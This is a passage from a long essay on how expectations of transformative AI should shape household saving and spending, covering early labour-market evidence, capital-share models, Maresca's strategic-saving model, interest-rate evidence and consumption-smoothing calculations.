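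None of these studies establishes that AI caused the falls. According to Fortune (2026), critics blame interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, and remote work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested several such explanations, and the gap persisted in most of those tests. But when they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the shortfall for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed, shrank from about 18 percent to 9 percent. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. The French study measured firms' use of AI only in early 2026, long after hiring had begun to slow.

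Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of a wider crisis in American survey data. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Unemployment figures can miss some of the harm, though, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed. A modest fund could soften the household's loss of income.

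So far, the disruption has been slow enough for savings and retraining to help. Over more than three and a half years, it has mostly closed off entry to certain jobs, while people already in them have stayed. But these figures come from before AGI, so we can't infer from them how fast things will move afterwards. They are also consistent with several ordinary years followed by a sudden takeoff, which is what Byrnes expects.

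These figures should matter a little to Joe, who gave gradual disruption a 10 percent chance and a fast takeoff 70 percent. Suppose he thinks they had an 80 percent chance of appearing if the disruption is going to be gradual and a 50 percent chance otherwise, since interest rates or remote work could also have produced them. His estimate for gradual disruption then rises from 10 percent to about 15, and the value he puts on a saved dollar rises from 0.54 to 0.67. He still does better to spend the dollar or give it away.

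## The view that people should build up capital before human work loses its value

An emergency fund pays the bills until someone finds another job. If AI ends up doing every job, people will need an income that doesn't depend on working, which owners of capital already have. Capital means factories, machines, data centres and software, along with the money and shares that give people a claim on them. On this view, people should turn wages into capital while they still earn wages.

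### Why money could buy more than it does now

The blogger L Rudolf L made this argument in December 2024, in reply to people who say that money won't matter after AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* restates it. AI would do all the work, including founding companies, so nobody could get rich by being good at a job. Everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at about the same rate. The economy might grow enormously while people's relative wealth stayed as it was when the change began.

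Rudolf starts by arguing that money is hard to turn into results today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, began two years before SpaceX and had far more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX overtook it. Very talented people are rare, outsiders struggle to recognise them, and many won't work for whoever pays most. But a company with an AI that does excellent research could make as many copies of it as it could afford to run. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI without finding any gifted founders.

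Ordinary people would also lose bargaining power. Modern states have needed educated and fairly prosperous workers to stay strong, and Rudolf thinks this is part of why they treat their citizens well. A state that runs on AI labour has less reason to do so. It might still pay everyone a basic income, which could end poverty in a rich enough economy. Rudolf worries most about a society where nobody can rise and a family's standing depends on what it owned before AGI.

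Rudolf acknowledges that AI raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years, but doesn't recommend chasing wealth. Rudolf would be sad if a reader took a job in quantitative finance because of the essay, and thinks this is an unusually good time to attempt something ambitious because the future order isn't settled yet.

### When capital stops needing workers

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the argument a firmer economic basis in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. As owners accumulate capital, each new machine earns less, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Workers earn more because they have more machines to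 work with. This has limited the inequality that capital would otherwise cause.

Economists call capital and labour complements when each needs the other. Robots that could build and run other robots would substitute for labour, so a shortage of workers would not make each additional robot less useful.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap one for the other. At 0.5, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 5 percent more machines per worker. At 2, it leads them to use about 20 percent more. If the elasticity stays constant, capital's share of all income is:

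capital's share = a × K^ρ ÷ (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity

K is capital, L is labour, and a sets the starting point. In the table, capital initially earns 35 percent of income and the number of workers stays fixed.

| Capital | Capital's share at elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| ×10 | 5% | 35% | 63% |
| ×100 | 0.5% | 35% | 84% |
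| ×1,000 | under 0.1% | 35% | 94% |

The owners' share keeps growing as they accumulate more capital only if the elasticity is above 1. Wages can rise too. In the last column, with 100 times as much capital, wages are about four times their starting level and the owners' income is about 41 times its starting level. Trammell and Patel accept that wages may be very high in absolute terms, so their argument is mainly about how well off people will be relative to one another.

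Most evidence suggests that capital does not easily replace labour in today's economy. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found this, at least for the United States. Their case therefore depends on AI replacing labour more easily than earlier machines did.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, incomes would become about as unequal as wealth is now.

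But people hold different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to building or running robots. Company shares will probably gain from automation, but the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1 percent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly ranks income from AI as more concentrated than income from capital in general, which is more concentrated than wages. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

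It could keep rising from there if the rich kept saving more and earning better returns. Small investors usually can't buy into private firms, for instance, and those firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a sizeable share of that future to start accumulating capital as early as possible and take unusually large risks with it, though they expect most people who try this to go bust. Someone who cares less about their relative wealth and would be content with a comfortable life has much less reason to gamble. Astral Codex Ten looked for a cleverer way to get a larger share but found little to suggest beyond being rich.

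Trammell and Patel propose that society respond with a steep, progressive tax on capital, agreed between countries so that owners can't escape it by moving their investments. Full automation might make redistribution easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. The tax would also reduce the advantage of building up capital early, so the more a saver expects it to succeed, the weaker the case for doing so. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* that the whole argument assumes people will still control their capital and property rights will survive.

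### The "permanent underclass"

By the spring of 2026, people in Silicon Valley were talking about a "permanent underclass". According to *Is 500k in SF the permanent underclass the tech world debates* (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun described this in the New York Times as the theory that people "have a limited window of time to build wealth" before AI and robots replace human labour. New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026) reproduces a passage in which she writes that most people she knows in the AI industry think the median person is "screwed". Kyle Chayka, in the New Yorker, treats "permanent underclass" as an online joke that reflects a sincere fear.

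The fear has changed how some people work. Datastream's *The Permanent Grind Class* describes people who joke about the underclass but are working harder than they ever have, because they think they have only a few years left to earn enough to escape it. They said this would take at least about $10 million. One wanted $50 million so that his parents and siblings would also be safe.

These anecdotes come from a small group of people who are unusually well paid and close to AI. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote that roughly 10,000 people who had worked for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia now had enough money to retire, while others earning less than $500,000 a year could work all their lives without accumulating as much. If escape really costs $10 million, most households have no reason to save under this theory, because they could never reach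 that sum.

Others have drawn political conclusions from this view. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the industry's warnings about an underclass when she called for new taxes on wealth and data centres. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* extends the idea to countries, which could permanently lose the ability to compete if they have no leading AI of their own. In that case a person's citizenship might matter more than their savings, as Todd suggested in recommending becoming a citizen of a country that controls AI wealth.

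### How far capital's share could rise

The economist Brian Albrecht replied to Trammell and Patel in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but points out that the share can stop rising well short of 100 percent. Labour's share would fall to zero only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task or capital kept growing forever relative to labour.

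Capital grows only while saving pays enough to attract savers. Albrecht assumes that savers want a return of perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year to put off spending. An investment must also cover the value that machines lose as they wear out or become obsolete. Fast progress makes AI better at replacing workers, but it also makes last year's AI hardware obsolete sooner. If hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year, a new machine has to earn about 33 percent a year to be worth building, no matter how many machines already exist.

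Albrecht therefore takes seriously a middle outcome in which capital's share of income reaches 50, 60 or 70 percent and then levels off. People would still earn wages and could keep buying capital, so the "window" for building wealth might never fully close. Trammell and Patel could answer that self-reproducing robots would clear even a 33 percent hurdle. Nobody knows whether they would, but if they did, a household that saves slowly would be shut out of building wealth rather than only falling behind.

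Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as they still matter to production. The more easily capital can grow and move, the more easily owners can respond to a tax by investing less, which leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing.

A fall in labour's share doesn't have to mean a fall in workers' incomes, since workers can own capital too. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) traces this point to the economist Luigi Pasinetti, who in 1962 worked out what happens when workers save and receive profits. It also describes a 2023 model by Bond and Kremens of how unequal financial frictions affect who gets what as automation becomes nearly complete. These frictions are obstacles such as high borrowing costs or investments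 closed to small savers. If they fall mainly on workers, telling workers to become owners won't be enough.

### A model of the race for wealth

Strategic saving means saving to hold a larger share of wealth than others when AI replaces human labour. Caleb Maresca of New York University modelled this in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025).

In the model, many identical households decide each year how much to spend and how much to keep as capital. They don't know when transformative AI will arrive, but they agree on how likely it is in each year. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 percent a year to 30 percent, and AI workers replace all human workers. The total amount of labour stays the same, so the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI workers that replaced them.

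Maresca assumes that richer households will control more of these AI workers, whether they get them through markets or politics. The rule is:

household's AI labour = (k ÷ K)^λ ÷ average of (k ÷ K)^λ over all households

Here k is the household's capital on the day AI arrives, K is the average household's capital, and λ (lambda) sets how much a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, as if the government gave each one an AI worker to replace its own labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more wealth gets 10 percent more AI labour. Maresca uses 1 as the baseline and thinks the true value could be much higher.

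For example, say half of all households own $50,000 each and the other half own $150,000.

| λ | AI labour going to the poorer half | AI labour going to the richer half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 1% | 99% |

A high λ intensifies the competition to build up capital among the rich but makes it almost irrelevant to everyone else. Suppose a household with a tenth of the average wealth doubles it. If λ is 1, its AI labour rises from 10 percent of an average household's to 20 percent. If λ is 4, it rises from at most 0.01 percent to at most 0.16 percent. People who say one needs $10 million to escape are in effect assuming a high λ, and if they are right, saving a few thousand dollars will make almost no difference to anyone's relative position.

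### What the race adds to the reason to save

A household in the model saves until the benefit of spending one more dollar today equals the benefit of keeping it. Maresca's condition for this is:

u′(c) = β × E[(1 + r) × u′(c next year)] + p × (λ ÷ k) × S

- u′(c) is the benefit of spending one more dollar when the household already spends c.
- β is how much a benefit next year counts compared with the same benefit now (0.99 in the model), and E means the average over whether AI arrives next year or not.
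- r is the ordinary return on capital.
- p is the chance that AI arrives next year.
- S is the value to the household of all the later income from one unit of AI labour, with β discounting each further year.

The terms before the plus sign come from the standard theory of saving, and Maresca adds the last term. One more dollar raises the household's capital by a fraction 1 ÷ k, which raises its AI labour by λ ÷ k. The extra AI labour pays off only if AI arrives.

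Suppose, with invented numbers, that every household has $200,000 of capital, λ is 1, and the later income from an average household's AI labour is worth $1,000,000 today. An extra dollar brings a household another 1/200,000 of that AI labour, worth $5. If the chance of AI arriving next year is 3 percent, the dollar earns an expected 15 cents on top of its ordinary return, which is very large by the standards of normal investment. For simplicity, this counts every dollar equally, though a dollar would mean less to a household that AI had already made rich.

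The bonus affects interest rates because in the model only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour, and money lent to others doesn't. Anyone who lends gives up the chance of a larger share, so borrowers have to pay them more. Maresca calculated the rates for two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive, one from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, and the other from the forecasting site Metaculus. These are the first-year rates.

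| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

The Metaculus forecasts put more of the probability in the next few years, so p is larger at the start and the one-year rate rises further. Timelines therefore strongly affect the motive to save, even when the takeoff itself stays the same.

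Most of the rise comes between λ = 0 and λ = 1. The increases after that are small, probably in part because the bonus shrinks as everyone saves. If all households in the example built up $400,000 instead of $200,000, an extra dollar would bring only half as much AI labour, and the 15 cents would fall to 7.5.

When λ is 1, households in the model save around 80 percent of output at first. Without the race, they would save less than usual and even run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later. People who favor spending more now reason the same way. Maresca calls the saving predictions "admittedly extreme" and expects real-world obstacles to moderate them. A family that spends half its pay on rent and food can't save 80 percent of it. China, one of the thriftiest large economies, saves a little over 40 percent.

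The households in the model also all start with equal wealth, can borrow without limit, and share the beliefs of people who follow AI closely. Maresca thinks most real households expect things to go on much as they are. The exact rates in the table therefore deserve little weight. The conclusion that the race strengthens the private reason to save is more robust, because the extra term is positive whenever AI might arrive soon and wealth has some influence on who controls it.

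### Everyone saves more and nobody's share rises

Since the households in the model are alike, they all respond to the bonus by saving more, and each ends up with the same share of AI labour it would have had anyway. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

A simplified version shows how this happens. Each household has $100,000 and can either spend another $20,000 or save it. The average household's AI labour will be worth $500,000, and λ is 1. Spending the money is worth $20,000 to the household. Apart from the race, saving it is worth only $10,000, because the household will be richer when it spends the money. The table gives one household's total benefit in thousands of dollars.

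| | Everyone else spends | Everyone else saves |
|---|---|---|
| This household spends | 520 | 437 |
| This household saves | 610 | 510 |

Saving is the better choice whatever other people do. But if everyone saves, each household gets 510 instead of the 520 it would get if everyone spent. Even if they all agreed to spend, any household could gain 90 by breaking the agreement.

Most people currently aren't racing. A household that saves strategically while others save as usual is in the bottom left of the table, where the gain is largest. As more people come to believe in the race, a household gains less by joining it and loses more by staying out.

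The dilemma also depends on the amount of AI labour being fixed. Maresca mentions that people might instead be able to create more AI labour by investing, as they can build more factories, but leaves this case for later work. Extra saving would then increase the amount of AI labour as well as change who owns it, and people who started late might still be able to buy in.

### How takeoff speed changes the motive

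In Maresca's model, people earn full wages until the day AI arrives and no wages afterwards. Even though the change is this abrupt, they have a strong motive to save. This counts against the claim on Issawiki that in a FOOM probably no selfish action would benefit the person who takes it. Building up capital could benefit them, provided they survive and prior wealth decides who controls AI. The model leaves out extinction, which would lower the bonus for saving in proportion to its probability.

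Output rises less abruptly in Maresca's takeoff. An economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles in under three years but never in one, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. Maresca suggests that a more gradual takeoff might change how people behave beforehand, but didn't model one.

Joe expects a fast takeoff. If a saved dollar would be worth 5 when prior wealth decides people's shares, he needed only a 27 percent chance of that happening to make saving worthwhile. The $5 of AI labour in the example above is one way a saved dollar could be worth that much. But if other households had doubled their wealth and Joe had kept up, an extra dollar would bring only $2.50. With that change alone, he would need about a 55 percent chance.

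A gradual takeoff gives people more years to turn wages into capital, but it also gives people who already own capital more years to earn returns on it. For example, a worker might save $12,000 at the end of each year, while a neighbour starts with $1 million and leaves it invested. Both earn 15 percent a year, a high return that a takeoff might bring.

| Years before wages end | Worker's capital | Neighbour's capital | Worker's as a share of neighbour's |
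|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $1,150,000 | 1.0% |
| 2 | $25,800 | $1,322,500 | 2.0% |
| 4 | $59,920 | $1,749,006 | 3.4% |
| 8 | $164,722 | $3,059,023 | 5.4% |

The worker is much better off with eight years than with one, and $164,722 might provide a modest income for life. But at these returns the worker's capital can never exceed 8 percent of the neighbour's, however long the takeoff lasts, because the neighbour's million earns $150,000 in the first year. With returns of 5 percent, the limit would be 24 percent. So in a gradual takeoff with high returns, workers may lose most of their chance to catch up while they still have jobs. A long wage boom like the one in the GATE model would raise the limit if workers saved most of the extra pay.

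A slower takeoff gives a household more time to build up a useful sum, but it helps less with the household's wealth relative to others, especially once everyone can see what is happening and starts saving too. It also gives voters more time to demand taxes on large fortunes. A gradual takeoff is better for a household that wants enough to live on, while one that wants to end up ahead of others would gain more from an abrupt takeoff that few people had prepared for.

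The same money can't always serve as both a safety margin and a long-term investment. Ana needs $33,000 to live on while she retrains. If she put it all into shares and their price halved in the year she lost her job, she would have to sell all of them for $16,500, which would last about eight and a half of the 14 months she needs.

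## The view that people should spend more now

Students borrow, middle-aged workers save, and pensioners spend their savings. Economists call this consumption smoothing. People shift money from years when they have plenty to years when they have little, because an extra dollar helps them more then.

Like the student, someone who expects AI to make everyone rich expects never again to be as poor as they are now, so it makes little sense for them to go without today to have slightly more later. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has even less reason to save. Both should spend more now. Maresca's race for shares of AI labour is a reason to save instead, but only if wealth determines who gets those shares.

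### Why both futures should raise interest rates

If enough people thought like this, interest rates would rise. Savers supply the money that other people borrow, so when fewer people save, borrowers have to offer more. The standard formula is:

r = ρ + γ × g + δ

- r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much less people value a benefit for each year they wait for it.
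- γ (gamma) is risk aversion, which here measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar shrinks as a person spends more. At 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, someone who spends ten times as much gets a tenth of the benefit from an extra dollar. At 2, they get a hundredth.
- g is the yearly growth in spending.
- δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction.

The table assumes impatience of 1 percent a year.

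| Expected future | Growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Real rate at γ = 1 | Real rate at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life goes on as now | 2% | 0 | 3% | 5% |
| AI makes people rich | 30% | 0 | 31% | 61% |
| AI threatens everyone | 2% | 10% | 13% | 15% |

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning on the Effective Altruism Forum to infer what investors expected from AI. Good and bad outcomes from AI would both raise long-term real interest rates, yet rates were low. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4 percent.

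They measured real rates with inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so they didn't have to guess how much inflation was expected by investors. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede periods of faster growth. The periods overlap and the four economies move together, so this is weaker evidence than the number of data points suggests. Later, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, found that the link between growth and real rates held up when they added inflation forecasts for 89 countries and tested how real rates respond to changes in expected growth, partly by using bursts of valuable patents.

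They also calculated how far the 30-year real rate should rise if investors shared various forecasts of transformative AI. They assumed an 85 percent chance that AI would bring 30 percent growth and a 15 percent chance that it would cause extinction.

| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
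| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The odds of a good or bad outcome hardly affect the predicted rate. With the 45 percent forecast, the rate is 5.8 percent if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3 percent if it is certain to kill everyone.

Chow and colleagues saw two ways to read the low interest rates of 2022. Investors may be right that transformative AI is decades away, in which case people who expect it soon should reconsider. Or investors may be wrong, in which case anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise, or can borrow cheaply and spend the money now. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will be dead next year. If they borrow $10 at no interest, they expect to repay $5 on average, so they would want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reached 100 percent.

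Chow and colleagues suggested that altruists could borrow in this way to fund AI safety work. Few households could do the same, because banks don't lend large sums for decades at the government's rate without collateral. For most people, the practical way to spend more now is to save less.

A bet on rising rates pays off only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to collect, so it fails if takeoff is so fast that an AI kills everyone overnight. Saving less or borrowing works even then, because the person has already enjoyed the money.

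### What bond prices show

When AI has improved, bond prices have moved in the opposite direction from what the formula predicts. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tracked yields on American government bonds (the return a buyer earns at the current price) around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. Taken literally, this means better AI made investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome was less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also showed that extinction and limitless plenty would affect bond prices in the same way, because an extra dollar is worth nothing in either case.

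A year later, Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, extended the test to 30 release dates up to December 2025. They sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later around each one. Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and didn't change significantly around the other 13. The pattern is weaker over a window of 30 trading days on each side than over 15, and it can lose statistical significance if two or three well-chosen dates are left out. It still suggests that investors consider AI when they price assets not directly connected with it.

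To fit the standard formula, the average release would have had to cut either expected growth by about 0.05 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the cuts add up to about 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the yearly chance. Andrews and Farboodi thought these numbers surprisingly large and looked at other explanations. AI's gains may go to shareholders, while people who hold safe bonds worry about their pay and save more. Rich investors may save most of their gains and put some of them into bonds. Faster growth may also make the government more likely to repay its debts.

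Maresca modelled the first of these explanations in another paper. Its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes growth rising from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. If this is right, we can learn little from low rates about whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

Nicholas Decker raised a different objection, which the economist Tyler Cowen quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* in January 2025. Growth can mean better things to buy as well as more of the same things. If AI leads to a drug that adds ten healthy years to a person's life, a dollar might do more for them in the future even if they are richer by then. That would give them a reason to save more, and interest rates could fall. The objection is strong for medicine, where people may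 badly want something that no one can sell them yet, but weaker for meals and holidays, which people can already enjoy.

### Real interest rates in late 2026

Real interest rates are no longer low. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, puts real yields on 23 November 2026 at 2.78 percent for 10-year American bonds and 3.19 percent for 30-year ones. The 10-year yield had risen by about a percentage point in a year. In August, an auction of 30-year inflation-linked bonds produced a real yield of 2.973 percent, the highest for that term since October 2001 (Enna, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*).

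The 30-year rate has therefore risen by about 1.6 points since the end of 2022. If expectations about AI caused the whole rise, it would lie between the 20 and 45 percent rows in the table above. That is far less than the rise we would expect if investors thought transformative AI had an even chance of arriving within five or ten years. Halperin made a similar point in March, when the rate was 2.75 percent, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He thought that rate ruled out any strong expectation of growth above 10 percent soon, but said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5 percent growth.

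AI may instead have raised rates because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which increases demand for credit whether or not anybody becomes rich later. Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) attributes much of this year's rise to a strong economy with heavy AI spending, and forecasts that yields will fall again once companies cut jobs or AI spending. A Reuters columnist suggested in May that bond investors might finally be adjusting to the AI investment boom.

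Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, found little sign that AI has raised the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. The natural rate has risen by about a point since 2020, but its changes over the three-day windows around AI news added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Their method could miss a belief that spread gradually between those windows, but their results don't support the idea that investors are preparing for explosive growth.

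Bond prices are weak evidence against an AI transformation in the next few years, and weaker than they seemed in 2023. They also directly affect the choice between spending and saving, because savings now earn more. At a real return of 3.19 percent, $1,000 grows to about $2,565 in today's money over 30 years, compared with about $1,610 at the late-2022 rate.

### How much less to save

Suppose Lena will earn $1,000,000 over her working life and must divide it between her working years and an equally long retirement. Her savings earn no interest. If she expected no AI transformation, she would spend $500,000 in each period. But she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will transform the world before she retires, and that her savings would then be worth nothing to her.

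Under the Effective Altruism Forum's rule of scaling saving by the chance of no transformation, Lena would save half the normal amount, or $250,000. Consumption smoothing gives a higher figure. She should save until the last dollar she spends now brings as much benefit as she expects from the last dollar she saves. If p is the chance that no transformation comes, this means:

savings ÷ spending now = p^(1 ÷ γ)

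With logarithmic utility, she should save half as much as she spends, so she spends $666,667 and saves $333,333, which is 67 percent of the normal amount. With risk aversion of 2, she should save about 71 percent as much as she spends, so she saves about $414,000, or 83 percent of the normal amount.

| Chance of no transformation | Forum rule | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
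| 90% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 48% |

The rule's savings target is too low because it ignores how poor Lena would be in an ordinary retirement. If she saved only $250,000, she would have a third as much to spend in retirement as she had while working. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar would then be worth three times as much to her as it is now. Even after halving this for the chance that she never needs it, a saved dollar is worth 1.5 times as much as a spent one. The rule's author also suspected that the right amount was somewhat higher.

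The rule would be exactly right for Lena if her risk aversion were about 0.63. Chow and colleagues use 1, and Andrews and Farboodi use 2 in their main example. The rule is closer to right if her retirement is shorter. If it is half as long as her working life, she should save 60 percent of the normal amount with risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility) and 78 percent with risk aversion of 2. Interest doesn't change the first figure and changes the second only a little.

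This also softens the earlier conclusion about Joe, who expects a fast takeoff. The next dollar he saves is worth only 0.54 of a spent one if he already saves a normal amount, but each remaining dollar of savings becomes more valuable as he cuts back. If the values in his table rise in proportion, as they do with logarithmic utility, he should stop cutting at about 70 percent of normal. So someone who strongly believes in a fast takeoff can justify a smaller pension, but would need to be nearly certain of it to justify having none.

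### How speed changes the amount

Lena's calculation assumes an abrupt transformation, which would make her savings nearly worthless whether it went well or badly. If the transformation is gradual, she might lose her job at 50, when widespread abundance is still 15 years away, and live on the money she had meant for retirement.

If half of the futures with a transformation include a period like this, in which her savings are as useful as in an ordinary retirement, the chance that she needs them rises from 50 to 75 percent. She should then save 86 percent of the normal amount with logarithmic utility, or 93 percent with risk aversion of 2.

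Maria, who mostly expects gradual disruption, should save more than normal if the years in between are hard. She values the next saved dollar at 2.01, so by the method used for Joe, she should save about a third more than someone who expected no change.

For a household, the growth rate in the formula is the growth of its own spending. World output could grow by 10 percent a year while a translator's pay disappeared. Under consumption smoothing, she would save more for those years, while a neighbour with valuable AI shares would spend more. Chow and colleagues argue that their case about interest rates doesn't depend on takeoff speed, because people only need to be rich by the time the bond matures. That may hold for investors as a group, but someone who has to pay rent every year can't wait until then.

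People also lose less by delaying spending if takeoff is gradual. If Lena's income starts to rise steeply, she can spend more then, having missed only a few holidays. A sudden catastrophe would leave her no chance to spend more.

### Two objections to spending early

The forum rule's author points out that a good outcome should make bucket-list items easier and cheaper. Suppose Lena wants a $5,000 trip and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI transforms the world, split evenly between plenty and extinction. If she waits and AI brings plenty, the trip might cost her almost nothing. If nothing changes, she can take it in ten years for the same price. She loses the trip only if everyone dies, which she gives a 25 percent chance. That risk may be enough to make her go now, but it is the only reason AI gives her to hurry. The case for spending now is stronger for things that can't wait,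 such as time with a parent who is 85.

A critic of Chow and colleagues raises the other objection by comparing the choice to a card game. A losing player should assume that the one card that can save them is coming, because otherwise nothing they do matters. In the same way, the critic argues, savings make no difference if everyone dies, so people should plan for the futures they survive. For example, someone who throws a huge party because the world may end will have to pay for it if the world doesn't end.

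I think this is right about the bill but wrong about the party.

Enjoyment before a catastrophe still counts, so a chance of extinction is a reason to spend somewhat earlier, but the gain is small. Suppose someone has $2 million of savings and future pay to spend over 50 years, or $40,000 a year, and learns that there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will die in five years. With logarithmic utility and free borrowing, their best plan is to spend about $73,000 a year for five years and, if they survive, about $36,000 a year after that. This benefits them only as much as spending 3 percent more every year under the old plan, and interest on the $164,000 they bring forward would reduce the gain.

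### Do people who fear catastrophe save less?

The closest historical parallel is the Cold War. The economist Joel Slemrod studied saving and the fear of nuclear war in 1986, and Chow and colleagues describe a small group of papers which found that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. They consider this evidence severely limited for judging how the risk of extinction affects saving. Fear of a war that some people would survive could also lead people to save more, to have something to live on afterwards. People who worry about war may also differ from others in ways that affect their saving.

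Chow and colleagues put more weight on studies of people whose life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached different parts of Malawi at different times, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment there, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people invested more in crops and livestock. In a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, people who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

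The college result provides little evidence about spending. A student who drops out may put the money into something that will outlast them and support their family, which would make no sense if everyone were going to die. The Malawi studies are better evidence, because they measured saving and investment directly and one of them changed only what people believed. But those people were learning about their own health from sources they had reason to trust. Someone reading AI researchers' wildly different estimates of catastrophe has much weaker evidence.

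## The view that helping others comes first, and how speed changes the help that works

People who put helping others first think they can make an AI catastrophe less likely, which would improve the prospects of everyone alive and everyone who might be born later. They object to spending the next few thousand dollars or few hundred hours on one household when that money and time could help everybody, though they accept small preparations such as a week's supply of bottled water.

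### Why the years before AGI may count for so much

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Politicians and courts would still deliberate at their usual pace. To show the problem, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into one decade. In that decade, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

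Decisions made in that kind of rush could settle who holds power for a very long time, and the best time to influence them may be before the rush begins. Rival governments might agree to share power while neither knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. New institutions also take years to set up.

Some people will lose influence they have today. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, by the research nonprofit Forethought, gives the example of engineers at AI companies, who can put pressure on their employers because they are hard to replace. They will lose most of that leverage once AI does AI research, so the paper suggests that they form something like an informal union now.

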